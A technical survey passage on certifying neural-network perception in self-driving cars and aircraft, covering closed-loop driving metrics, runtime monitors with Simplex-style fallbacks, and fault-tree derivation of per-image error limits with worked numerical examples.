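Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used published results for seven systems instead of running new tests. They took the average distance between each system's planned path and a reference path treated as correct, and compared it with the system's driving score on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the values they list give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither correlation is strong enough to establish a relationship.

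Offline scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which offline error and closed-loop failure rates followed a consistent curve as models of a single type received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different types of model.

### Weighting an error by its effect on the vehicle's plan

A planning-aware metric scores an error by what the vehicle would do because of it. One way to calculate this is to run the planner on the network's output and again on the correct answer, then compare the consequences of the two plans in the true scene. If both plans are equally safe, the metric does not penalize the error.

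Suppose two detectors each miss one car out of 100, so both have a detection score of 99%. In each case, the missed car is stationary in the vehicle's lane, and the detector takes 1.5 seconds to notice it. The vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second, so it travels 15 metres before it starts to brake. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it then needs another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop.

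| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car at first | 40 m | 20 m |
| Distance left when braking starts | 25 m | 5 m |
| Result | Stops 15 m short | Hits the car at about 7 m/s |

The impact speed is √(10² − 2 × 5 × 5) ≈ 7 metres per second, or about 25 kilometres per hour. A metric based on impact speed would give detector A a penalty of zero and detector B a penalty of 7. If the vehicle could brake twice as hard, it would stop just in time even with detector B. Engineers therefore have to recalculate such a metric whenever they change the planner or the brakes.

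The local specifications that Păsăreanu's group derived for TaxiNet follow a similar principle, because they count an estimate as wrong only if it could lead to an unsafe state. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, applies the principle to a system's planned path. It takes a real recorded scene, simulates the car following the plan for four seconds, and calculates

score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P)/12.

N measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and D measures whether it stays on the drivable area. T measures whether it keeps enough time to avoid a collision, C measures comfort, and P measures progress along the route. N and D multiply everything else, so an at-fault collision can reduce the score to zero however well the car does otherwise.

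Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score across eight systems, much better than the result for distance from the reference path. With only eight systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

The driving score is also a poor measure of safety. In Bench2Drive, a car that finishes its route but hits another vehicle scores 60 out of 100, while a car that stops halfway without hitting anything scores 50. NAVSIM's progress measure had a correlation of 0.83 with this score. Its collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on it.

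SafeDrive scored best of the eight systems on the collision measure but came fifth in the closed loop. Wang's group attributes this mainly to penalties for driving too slowly. But the group also says that slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules behind these results, so the reason is uncertain. To find out whether NAVSIM predicts safety, researchers would have to compare its scores with closed-loop collision rates.

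NAVSIM also cannot show how other drivers would respond. If the car cuts in front of another vehicle, that vehicle continues along its recorded path, even though a real driver might brake or swerve.

Some metrics estimate an error's effect on the plan indirectly. Codevilla's group gave steering errors more weight at higher speeds, where they should matter more, but this did not improve the correlation with completed trips. Aich and colleagues weighted each error by the network's uncertainty. They ran the network several times on the same image, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time, and measured how much the outputs varied. Their metric had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier metric they tried. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they measured uncertainty by comparing several separate networks.

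However, a network can make a dangerous error with little uncertainty. If it confidently fails to detect a pedestrian, its outputs hardly vary, so the metric gives the error very little weight, even though a certifier would probably consider it one of the most serious errors.

The next table lists the main results. The correlations are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different driving tasks and the last three rows compare only the systems' rankings.

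| Study | Score on recorded data | Closed-loop measure | Correlation, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Steering error, front camera | Trips completed | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Steering error, three cameras | Trips completed | 0.77 |
| Aich and colleagues | Two counts of substantial steering errors | Driving score | 0.22 and 0.56 |
| Aich and colleagues | Error weighted by uncertainty | Driving score | 0.69 |
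| Wang and colleagues | Distance from the reference path | Driving score | 0.36 as reported |
| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM score | Driving score | 0.90 |
| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM collision measure only | Driving score | 0.45 |

A high correlation can show that one system tends to drive better than another, but it would not give a certifier a failure rate. The best of several systems may still be unsafe.

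### What simulation can and cannot show

One failed run shows that the simulated system can fail, but even thousands of successful runs do not rule out failure, because they test only separate points in a continuous range of scenes. If a failure occurs only when three parameters each fall within a particular 1% of their range, only one random scene in a million would trigger it, and 4,000 runs would have about a 0.4% chance of including such a scene. A guided search may do better if the safety margin shrinks as scenes get closer to the failure, but it can miss a failure if the margin does not shrink in nearby scenes.

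A search cannot find failures in conditions that the engineer left out. The TaxiNet scenes, for example, included rain and clouds but not snow or other aircraft. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) search for scenes in which a simulated car fails to brake for a pedestrian. Because of this limit, they do not claim that their search is complete. They use the failures they find to add missing conditions to the scene description, then search again.

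They also separate failures within the operational design domain from failures outside it. Their search found that the car sometimes failed to brake for children, who are harder to detect because they appear small in the image. Developers have to fix this because children cross ordinary roads. A failure in extreme fog may instead mean that the car should not drive in such fog. However, developers could misuse this distinction to dismiss inconvenient failures.

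Both successes and failures depend on how realistic the simulator is. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), a follow-up to Ul Haq's study, compared three steering networks on real driving videos and on simulated videos with similar roads and steering. For two of the networks, the average errors on real and simulated images differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the matched pairs. For the third, the difference was that small in only 66% of pairs, and in all the others the error was larger on simulated images. Tests in this simulator could therefore produce false alarms for that network.

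The follow-up concludes that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones, but its tolerance is generous. The networks' average errors on the real test images were about 0.9 to 1.4 degrees, so a network's error could more than double in simulation and still count as consistent. The matched scenes were all sunny, so the comparison does not cover rain or fog.

Simulators can also miss failures that occur on real roads. Aich and colleagues note that CARLA does not simulate uneven surfaces such as brick roads and potholes, which can greatly affect how a car drives. They therefore tested smaller networks on a radio-controlled car in a pedestrian plaza. In those tests, the uncertainty-weighted metric predicted completed trips best, but a plain average of the steering and throttle errors had a higher correlation with the driving score.

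## Monitors and fallbacks during operation

Even the best retrained version of TaxiNet failed some of its simulated runs. Runtime assurance is a way to use a network that will sometimes be wrong. A monitor checks the system during operation and hands control to a trusted fallback before an error can cause harm. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the fallback work, rather than that the network is always right.

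*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the unreliable controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. Auto GCAS does not need a model of the pilot. Similarly, a safety system for a neural network does not need a model of the network if it works the same way, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof of the safety mechanism.

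### Switching before the last recoverable state

In the standard design, the Simplex architecture, the network controls the vehicle most of the time, and a monitor switches control to a verified backup controller when necessary. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on. A vehicle can reach an unrecoverable state before any accident has happened. Hobbs's group gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour.

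At each step, the monitor calculates the next state that the network's command would produce. If that state is recoverable, the system executes the command. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over while the current state is still recoverable. VerSAILLE uses a similar invariant but proves in advance that every command the network could give is acceptable. A runtime monitor checks only the current command, so it works for networks far too large to verify.

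The monitor has to allow for the time until its next check. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. It can brake at rate B, its brakes take r seconds to respond, and the monitor runs every T seconds. If the car's speed stays constant until the brakes respond, the monitor can leave the network in control only if

gap ≥ v(T + r) + v²/2B.

At 20 metres per second, with B = 5 metres per second squared, r = 0.3 seconds and T = 0.5 seconds, the gap must be at least 56 metres. If the gap is 50 metres, the backup controller has to brake immediately. The car needs 46 metres to stop, and by the next check only 40 would be left. If the network could accelerate the car between checks, the margin would have to be larger. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin, based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length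 of a time step.

The recoverable states are hard to calculate for more complicated vehicles, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on safe switching. If engineers can prove only a small set of states recoverable, the backup controller takes over more often than necessary. Auto GCAS avoids calculating the whole set by repeatedly predicting the path of its recovery manoeuvre and checking it against a map of the terrain. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace the advance proof of the backup controller, which can then be a neural network itself. If the newest plan fails the check, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed.

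The monitor needs stronger evidence than the network. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that a network failure must never be able to disable the monitor. For example, if both receive images from the same processing software, that software needs the same level of assurance as the monitor. Hobbs and her co-authors caution that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

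### What a monitor can check

A Simplex monitor checks the vehicle's physical state. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors for networks into three other kinds, according to whether they check the operational design domain, the input or the network's own behaviour. Each kind can miss different problems:

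| What the monitor checks | Example of a warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The aircraft is outside the permitted approach path | Network errors in permitted conditions |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The image is much darker than the training images | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| Network behaviour | Confidence is low, or neuron values are unusual | Confident errors with normal neuron values |
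| Physical state | The aircraft can barely stop before the runway edge | Any danger hidden by a wrong state estimate |

A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images will reject some that the network would have handled correctly, and it can miss errors on familiar images. Checking the network's behaviour is a more direct way to look for errors, but a disturbance that misleads the network can also affect the values the monitor uses. The guard on TaxiNet's neuron values is a monitor of this kind, while the monitor derived from TaxiNet's weakest assumption checks sequences of estimates.

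### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario's group tested the three kinds on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The network trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the test used 2,212 images of 79 other runways. A result counted as correct only if the network's box around the runway closely matched the true one.

The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted approach. The input monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness and colour saturation, and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training images. The behaviour monitor compared values near the network's output with those that had accompanied correct detections in training. The table gives the results per 1,000 images, with the last column calculated from the published figures:

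| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Input | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Behaviour | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct results. Results on the images they accepted were only slightly more reliable than results on the full set. The domain monitor rejected 205 images per 1,000 and caught 46 errors, while rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41. The input monitor also did little better than chance. The behaviour monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

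These figures are a somewhat unfair measure of the domain monitor, which is meant to stop the system from operating outside its permitted conditions even when the network is right. But the monitor could not check the weather, because the dataset did not record it.

The input monitor was much more useful on images that the group had altered with fog, blur, noise or extra brightness. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images, and the monitor missed errors on only 1.2%. However, it accepted just 5% of the foggy images. With medium noise, it rejected every image, which left no undetected errors but also no usable results. But with a medium frosted-glass blur, it caught fewer than a sixth of the errors.

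Dario and colleagues conclude that monitored systems are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use. The experiment treats each image separately, so it does not show how many landings the aircraft would have to abandon or which missed errors would endanger it.

### Safety nets

A safety net lists all errors in advance, so they don't have to be detected during operation. Christensen and colleagues built simplified collision-avoidance systems this way. The systems must agree with the original lookup table in every state it lists, which is much stricter than an accuracy target. In the system for climbs and descents, 99.9% accuracy would allow about 36,000 wrong advisories.

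The system rounds each encounter to the nearest listed state, then checks for a stored correction. It overrides the network only where the network's advisory is known to be wrong, so there are no false alarms.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the override table | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
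| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per advisory | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

A less accurate network would need a larger override table, but the combined system would still give the right advisory in every listed state. Most of the climb and descent system's size comes from the way the table stores its entries. Christensen's group estimates that a more compact format would shrink that system from 223 MiB to about 20 MiB.

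The guarantee does not cover the gaps between listed states, which can be wide. The system for turns lists 41 values for the intruder's bearing, about 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The original table-based systems interpolate between neighbouring entries instead of rounding, so their advice between listed states may differ from the safety net's.

The simplified systems are also much smaller than the real ones. The system for turns assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and each of its networks covers 53,792 states. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion states per network. A safety net is not feasible for TaxiNet because nobody can list every image and its correct answer.

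### Missed hazards and needless fallbacks

Where engineers cannot list the errors, they have to choose how sensitive the monitor should be. Suppose a vehicle makes 100,000 trips, and on 100 of them the network makes an error that will cause an accident unless the monitor catches it. The fallback is not perfectly safe either, and causes an accident once in every 1,000 uses. Three settings of the monitor might give these results:

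| Setting | Hazards missed | Needless fallbacks | Accidents from missed hazards | Accidents from fallbacks | Total accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 20.2 |
| Medium | 2 | 5,000 | 2 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| High sensitivity | 0 | 30,000 | 0 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

The most sensitive monitor setting catches every hazard but causes the most accidents, because it triggers the fallback so often. If the fallback were perfectly safe, this setting would be the safest, but it would still interrupt 30% of trips. Engineers therefore can't choose a setting without knowing how dangerous the fallback is. A taxiing aircraft might simply stop, while a landing aircraft might have to climb away and try again, which uses fuel and takes it back into traffic.

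False alarms can also lead people to disable the monitor. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Its developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to decide that Auto GCAS should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible.

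### When the monitor needs what the network knows

A physical-state monitor needs the state as an input, which is a problem if the state comes from the network. Suppose TaxiNet places the aircraft on the centre line when it is 7 metres to one side. A monitor that relies on this estimate will not detect the danger. A monitor with its own accurate position would detect it, but then the aircraft could steer by that position and would not need TaxiNet. The runway experiment has the same problem, because its domain monitor used the aircraft's recorded position, which a vision-based landing system is meant to estimate.

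*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) adds a failure detector and a fallback to TaxiNet. Each time the detector flags an image, the fallback slows the aircraft and can eventually stop it. The design assumes that a noisy measurement of position and heading is available at those times, which is reasonable only if the aircraft has another sensor that still works when the camera image is misleading.

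The main reply to the objection is that a fallback usually needs less information than the task. A position measurement that is too noisy for following the centre line may be good enough for stopping on the runway. A car does not have to identify an object to avoid hitting it.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a design that uses this difference. Its safety layer detects obstacles with a lidar scanner and a geometric algorithm, independently of the car's neural network. If the network misses an obstacle that the safety layer has found, the car brakes to a stop. Detection is guaranteed for an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

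y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. For example, with k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the safety layer detects an obstacle 0.8 metres high from 60 metres away. If the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and the lidar scans twice a second, its highest safe speed is about 22 metres per second. An obstacle 0.3 metres high is certain to be detected only within 10 metres, which reduces the safe speed to about 8 metres per second. A certifier can check this limit without any evidence about the network.

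The guarantee assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. It does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. The original design also brakes for obstacles in neighbouring lanes. To reduce needless braking, Bansal's group lets the safety layer use the lane markings the network detects to tell which obstacles are in the car's own lane.

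The new design is riskier than the original if the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong. Suppose the probability is 0.5 that a lane error leads to an accident, 0.8 that a missed obstacle does, and 0.5 that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the paper's formulas give an accident probability of 0.9 without a safety layer, 0.5 with the original design and 0.7 with the new one.

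Bansal and colleagues prove that the new design still protects against a missed obstacle if the lane markings are detected correctly. They count lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output, but both can fail on the same bad image. Engineers would have to measure how often this happens before accepting less protection in exchange for fewer stops.

### Keeping a safe way to stop

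Other designs ensure that the vehicle can always reach safety without the perception network. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that plans two paths at every step. One continues the task using the network's estimates. The other leads to a recovery set, a set of states in which the vehicle can remain safe using only its other sensors. For a taxiing aircraft, these are the states in which it has stopped on the runway, and it needs only a speed sensor.

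The fallback plan has to allow for errors in the last estimates of position and angle made before it begins. In the taxiing study, the runway extends 6 metres either side of the centre line, and the controller tolerates errors of up to 1.3 metres and 7 degrees. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 5 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and is estimated to be pointing 10 degrees away from the centre line. The true angle could be 17 degrees, so the aircraft could drift sideways by 1.8 metres over the 6.25 metres it needs to stop. If it brakes immediately without steering, it is sure to stay on the runway only if its estimated position is within 6 − 1.8 − 1.3 = 2.9 metres of the centre line.

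The monitor still has to detect when the network's error exceeds the tolerated limits. Sinha's group trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then simulated 100 runs in which the weather or light could get worse. For each run with an excessive error, they recorded how unusual the image was when the error first occurred. They then set the monitor's threshold to catch a chosen share of these errors.

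In 900 further runs, the monitor missed no more errors than the calculated limit allowed. With overall risk limited to 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback stopped the aircraft, it would otherwise have failed. The monitor rarely triggered when the network's error stayed within the limits. These results support the method for the simulated mix of weather, but the guarantee weakens if operating conditions differ from those in the calibration runs.

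Even without such a change, the method needs more than 9 recorded runs with an excessive error to limit the risk to 10%, and more than 999 to limit it to 0.1%.

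## From a system failure budget to an error rate per image

Sinha's group chose its risk limits for an experiment, but on a certified aircraft the limit depends on how much harm a failure could do. A quantitative safety objective is the highest acceptable average probability of a given failure, usually per flight hour. If engineers can divide such an objective among the parts of a system, they may be able to derive a limit on the error rate per image, which is what network developers measure.

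### Objectives and fault trees

A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average, according to Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Clavière and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure.

Aviation has so far applied these objectives only to hardware. For conventional software, developers follow a process that becomes stricter as the possible harm increases. Pai expects that authorities will also require numerical objectives for learned components. A trained network always gives the same output for the same image, so its failure probability is how often it receives an image that it gets wrong.

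A fault tree divides an objective among the parts of a system. The failure that engineers want to avoid is at the top, with its possible causes below. If any one cause is enough to produce the failure, engineers add the probabilities. If several causes have to occur together, engineers multiply them, which is valid only if the causes are independent.

For example, suppose a cockpit alert fails if the display breaks (1 in 10,000 flights), the computer breaks (2 in 10,000) or the detector misses its target (4 in 10,000). The alert then fails on at most 7 flights in 10,000. With a backup display, both displays would have to break, which would happen on 1 in 100 million flights if they break independently.

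### A braking system that looks for no-entry signs

In *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, Pai assesses a system adapted from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024). A forward-facing camera films the airport while the aircraft taxis, and a network checks each image for no-entry signs. If it detects a sign in enough images, the system warns the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the warning. The pilots remain responsible for spotting the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure.

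The decision uses 12 images because there is little time to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system must be able to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. At that speed, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to stop if it decelerates at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection.

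The fault tree allows missed signs to cause a failure on 4 flights in 10,000. Aircraft pass two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves that rate and sets the objective at 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The objective applies only when a sign is present.

Pai also corrects the original fault tree, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. Even when every device is working normally, a warning can be missing because the network did not recognise the sign.

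### The error rate allowed per image

The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in each image and the misses are independent, the failure probability is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is

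792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.000047.

The terms for eight or more misses add about 0.000003, so the total is 0.00005, a quarter of the objective. The failure probability reaches the objective of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore sets 0.124 as the limit for the network's true miss rate and requires a rate of at most 0.1 in testing, which leaves a margin.

The limit depends strongly on the confirmation rule. The same formula gives a limit of about 0.17 if the rule requires five detections and about 0.08 if it requires seven. Dmitriev's group had used a threshold of five and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19, based on the Poisson distribution, which is usually used as an approximation for rare events. Pai's formula gives a failure probability of 0.0004 for those values, twice the objective. Most of the difference between 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the threshold, and the rest comes from the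 choice of distribution.

A lower threshold also makes false alarms more likely, because fewer mistaken detections are enough to trigger one. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and acknowledges that the current requirements are too optimistic because they don't account for them.

### How many test images

Testing gives only an estimate of the true miss rate. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, the bound behind the sample sizes for perception contracts, in a version that covers errors in both directions and so has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). Pai sets the tolerance ε to half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, which is 0.012, and the probability δ of exceeding it to 0.001. The result is

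n ≥ ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393.

A network that misses the sign in 10% of 26,393 test images has a true miss rate of at most 11.2%, with 99.9% confidence. If misses were independent, the system would fail in about 1 in 10,000 operations, half the rate the objective allows.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it requires more samples than necessary when something is known about the distribution. Pai notes that a normal approximation could reduce the number of samples. For a miss rate near 0.1, the approximation would require about 7,000 images.

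Both numbers are for independent samples. At 12 images per approach to a sign, 26,393 images could come from only about 2,200 approaches. If the images from each approach were all right or all wrong together, they would count as only about 2,200 samples, and the tolerance would grow from 0.012 to about 0.042. A measured rate of 0.1 would then be compatible with a true rate of 0.142, which is over the limit.

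### When the misses come together

Consecutive images of a sign are nearly identical, so whatever hides it in one image will often hide it in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes detections at nearby times as highly correlated, although standard tracking software treats them as independent.

If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, but always in either all 12 images of an operation or none, the system fails in 10% of operations, which is 500 times the objective. It would fail even more often if the misses always came in groups of exactly seven, the fewest that cause a failure. An operation contains 1.2 misses on average, so the system would fail in 1.2/7, or 17%, of operations. But if the network missed exactly every tenth image, no operation would contain more than two misses and the system would never fail.

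| How the misses occur, at an average of 10% per image | Failure probability | Multiple of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly every tenth image | 0 | 0 |
| Independently | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| In every image on 1% of approaches, independently on the rest | 0.01 | 50 |
| In all 12 images together | 0.1 | 500 |
| In groups of exactly seven | 0.17 | 860 |

To guarantee the objective for every possible pattern, the limit would have to be 0.0002 × 7/12, or about 0.00012. That is about one miss in 8,600 images, and roughly a thousand times stricter than 0.124.

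Driving studies also suggest that the pattern of errors can matter more than the average error rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (*Modeling Perception Errors*, 2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle ahead more of the time prevented more collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect, and even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

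### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says engineers must verify the finished component on realistic, correlated image sequences. Pai adds that random errors lie between perfect detection and consistent failure. A network verified to meet requirements based on random errors should therefore meet the objective too.

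A simplified model is a reasonable way to choose a development target, but the second argument does not hold for the per-image requirement. The network in the third row of the table misses exactly 10% of images, as Pai's requirement allows, yet the system fails 50 times too often. Testing on correlated images does not solve this problem if the tester only measures the share of images missed.

An average miss rate can hide the dangerous cases. Suppose glare makes the network miss the sign throughout 4 approaches in 10,000. These misses alone would make the system fail twice as often as the objective allows, but they would add only 0.0004 to the miss rate per image. Pai's test has a tolerance of 0.012, so it could not reliably detect an increase that small.

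Pai's requirements also include the objective itself, which is that the whole component fails to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 operations. Verifying this requirement on complete approaches would support the system claim, because each approach counts as one success or failure regardless of how the missed images are distributed within it. If a tester observed no failures in about 15,000 independent approaches, the failure probability would be below 0.0002 with 95% confidence. Those approaches would have to represent the airports, weather and light in which the aircraft will operate.

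The per-image limit is then a useful guide for developers, but meeting it is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for the system to meet its objective. A network that missed exactly every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5 and still confirm every sign. A certifier could not conclude from the per-image miss rate alone that the system meets its objective.

### Automotive arguments about sequences of errors

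Car engineers have tried to include the pattern of errors in the safety argument from the start. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points to the gap between claims such as "at most 89 crashes per million miles" and "the detector identifies 87% of traffic lights". Its template for safety arguments, ISCaP, connects the two through hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it.

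One of their examples is a car waiting to turn left. A single missed detection of an oncoming vehicle may do no harm, but several in a row can make the car turn into its path. The template breaks the crash probability down into how often the situation arises, how often the dangerous sequence occurs in it and how often a crash follows. Suppose the situation arises once in 100 hours, the dangerous sequence occurs in 1 in 10,000 of those cases, and half of these end in a crash. The contribution to the crash rate is then

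0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.0000005 per hour.

Salay's group further divides the error rate by conditions that affect perception, and finally into per-frame rates that developers can test. This last step again needs evidence about how errors follow one another from frame to frame.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the template to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software keeps tracking the vehicle through brief gaps in detection but loses it after nine consecutive misses. Another five misses lead to a crash.

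If each image had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability that any given 14 images were all misses would be 0.1¹⁴, or 1 in 100 trillion. Now suppose that the overall miss rate is still 10%, but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The probability becomes

0.1 × 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.025,

or 1 in 40. Developers therefore have to measure how long misses last as well as how often they occur. A Markov chain can represent this persistence, but a model that redraws each error independently cannot.

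According to Pai, Simon Burton and colleagues wrote contracts for components that detect pedestrians. They later used subjective logic, which tracks how much evidence supports a probability, to judge whether a component meets its contract. They suggested that the method could also help engineers choose target values, but Pai notes that they did not explain how. A contract can therefore state a performance target without showing that the target is strict enough for the vehicle.

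### Estimating reliability from the network upwards

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start at the other end, with evidence about the trained network. They estimate the probability that it misclassifies a random input from operation. The method divides the possible inputs into small cells and calculates

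λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the network's error rate there. For example, if 90% of inputs fall in cells with an error rate of 0.1% and the rest in cells with an error rate of 5%, the overall rate is 0.59%.

This makes it possible to use evidence about small neighbourhoods in a system-level argument. Unlike local robustness, λᵢ takes the correct label into account. The weights also make errors on common inputs count for more than errors on rare ones.

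Dong's group tested the method on an artificial problem with two input numbers, dividing the input space into 62,500 cells. The network got 1.8% of the test points wrong, while the method estimated an operational error rate of 0.49%. The group attributes the lower estimate to the network's robustness, but the method may also have missed some errors. Many cells contain no labelled data, so the method treats the network's most common answer in such a cell as correct, even if the network is consistently wrong there.

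The reported upper confidence bound also looks too low. Dong and colleagues give 0.4899%, but their formula and the variance in their results table give about 0.9%.

Images have far too many cells to check them all, so the group compresses each image to a few numbers, estimates how common different kinds of image are, and samples a limited number of neighbourhoods. This requires further assumptions, including that the collected images represent real operation and that inputs are evenly distributed within each neighbourhood. The group acknowledges that some of its assumptions are hard to justify in practice.

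One case study uses a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. A fault tree shows how misclassifying an object could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. Dong's group suggests basing the acceptable risk on the record of human divers and remote operators, but notes that such data are scarce. Without a numerical target at the top of the tree, the study cannot show whether the network's estimated error rate is low enough.

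The method also treats successive inputs as independent. An estimate of λ could serve as p in Pai's formula, but it would not show how many images in the same approach are likely to fail together.

### Separate estimates for each situation

One cause of dependence is that all the images in an approach share the same weather and light. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations and estimates a component's performance separately in each. It builds on the earlier contracts in subjective logic, which made a single claim for all conditions.

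They tested it on a detector, YOLOv12, with images from a large driving dataset. For people in the images, the results included:

| Situation | People present | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The overall estimate looks precise because it is based on many cases, but it does not show the poor result in fog. The estimate for fog is very uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 45%. CUBICS shows this uncertainty, so engineers can see where to collect more data or restrict operation.

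The estimates start from a neutral assumption equivalent to one success and one failure, so 5 detections out of 22 give 25% instead of 23%. In one situation, a foggy night, the data contained a single truck, which the detector missed. The raw detection rate would be 0%, but CUBICS estimates 33% and marks the estimate as highly uncertain.

The method updates its estimates as new results arrive. If the system estimates an 80% chance of rain, the method counts 0.8 of each result toward the rainy situation and 0.2 toward the dry one. This helps when the vehicle cannot identify its surroundings exactly, but frequent mistakes about the weather make the two situations look more alike than they are.

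The braking system shows why separate estimates matter. Suppose its network misses 5% of images in clear weather and 55% in fog, and a tenth of operations are in fog. The average miss rate is still 10%. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the system fails in about 53% of foggy operations and almost never in clear ones. The overall failure probability is 5.3%, more than 260 times the objective. Applying Pai's formula separately to each situation would reveal the high failure rate in fog.

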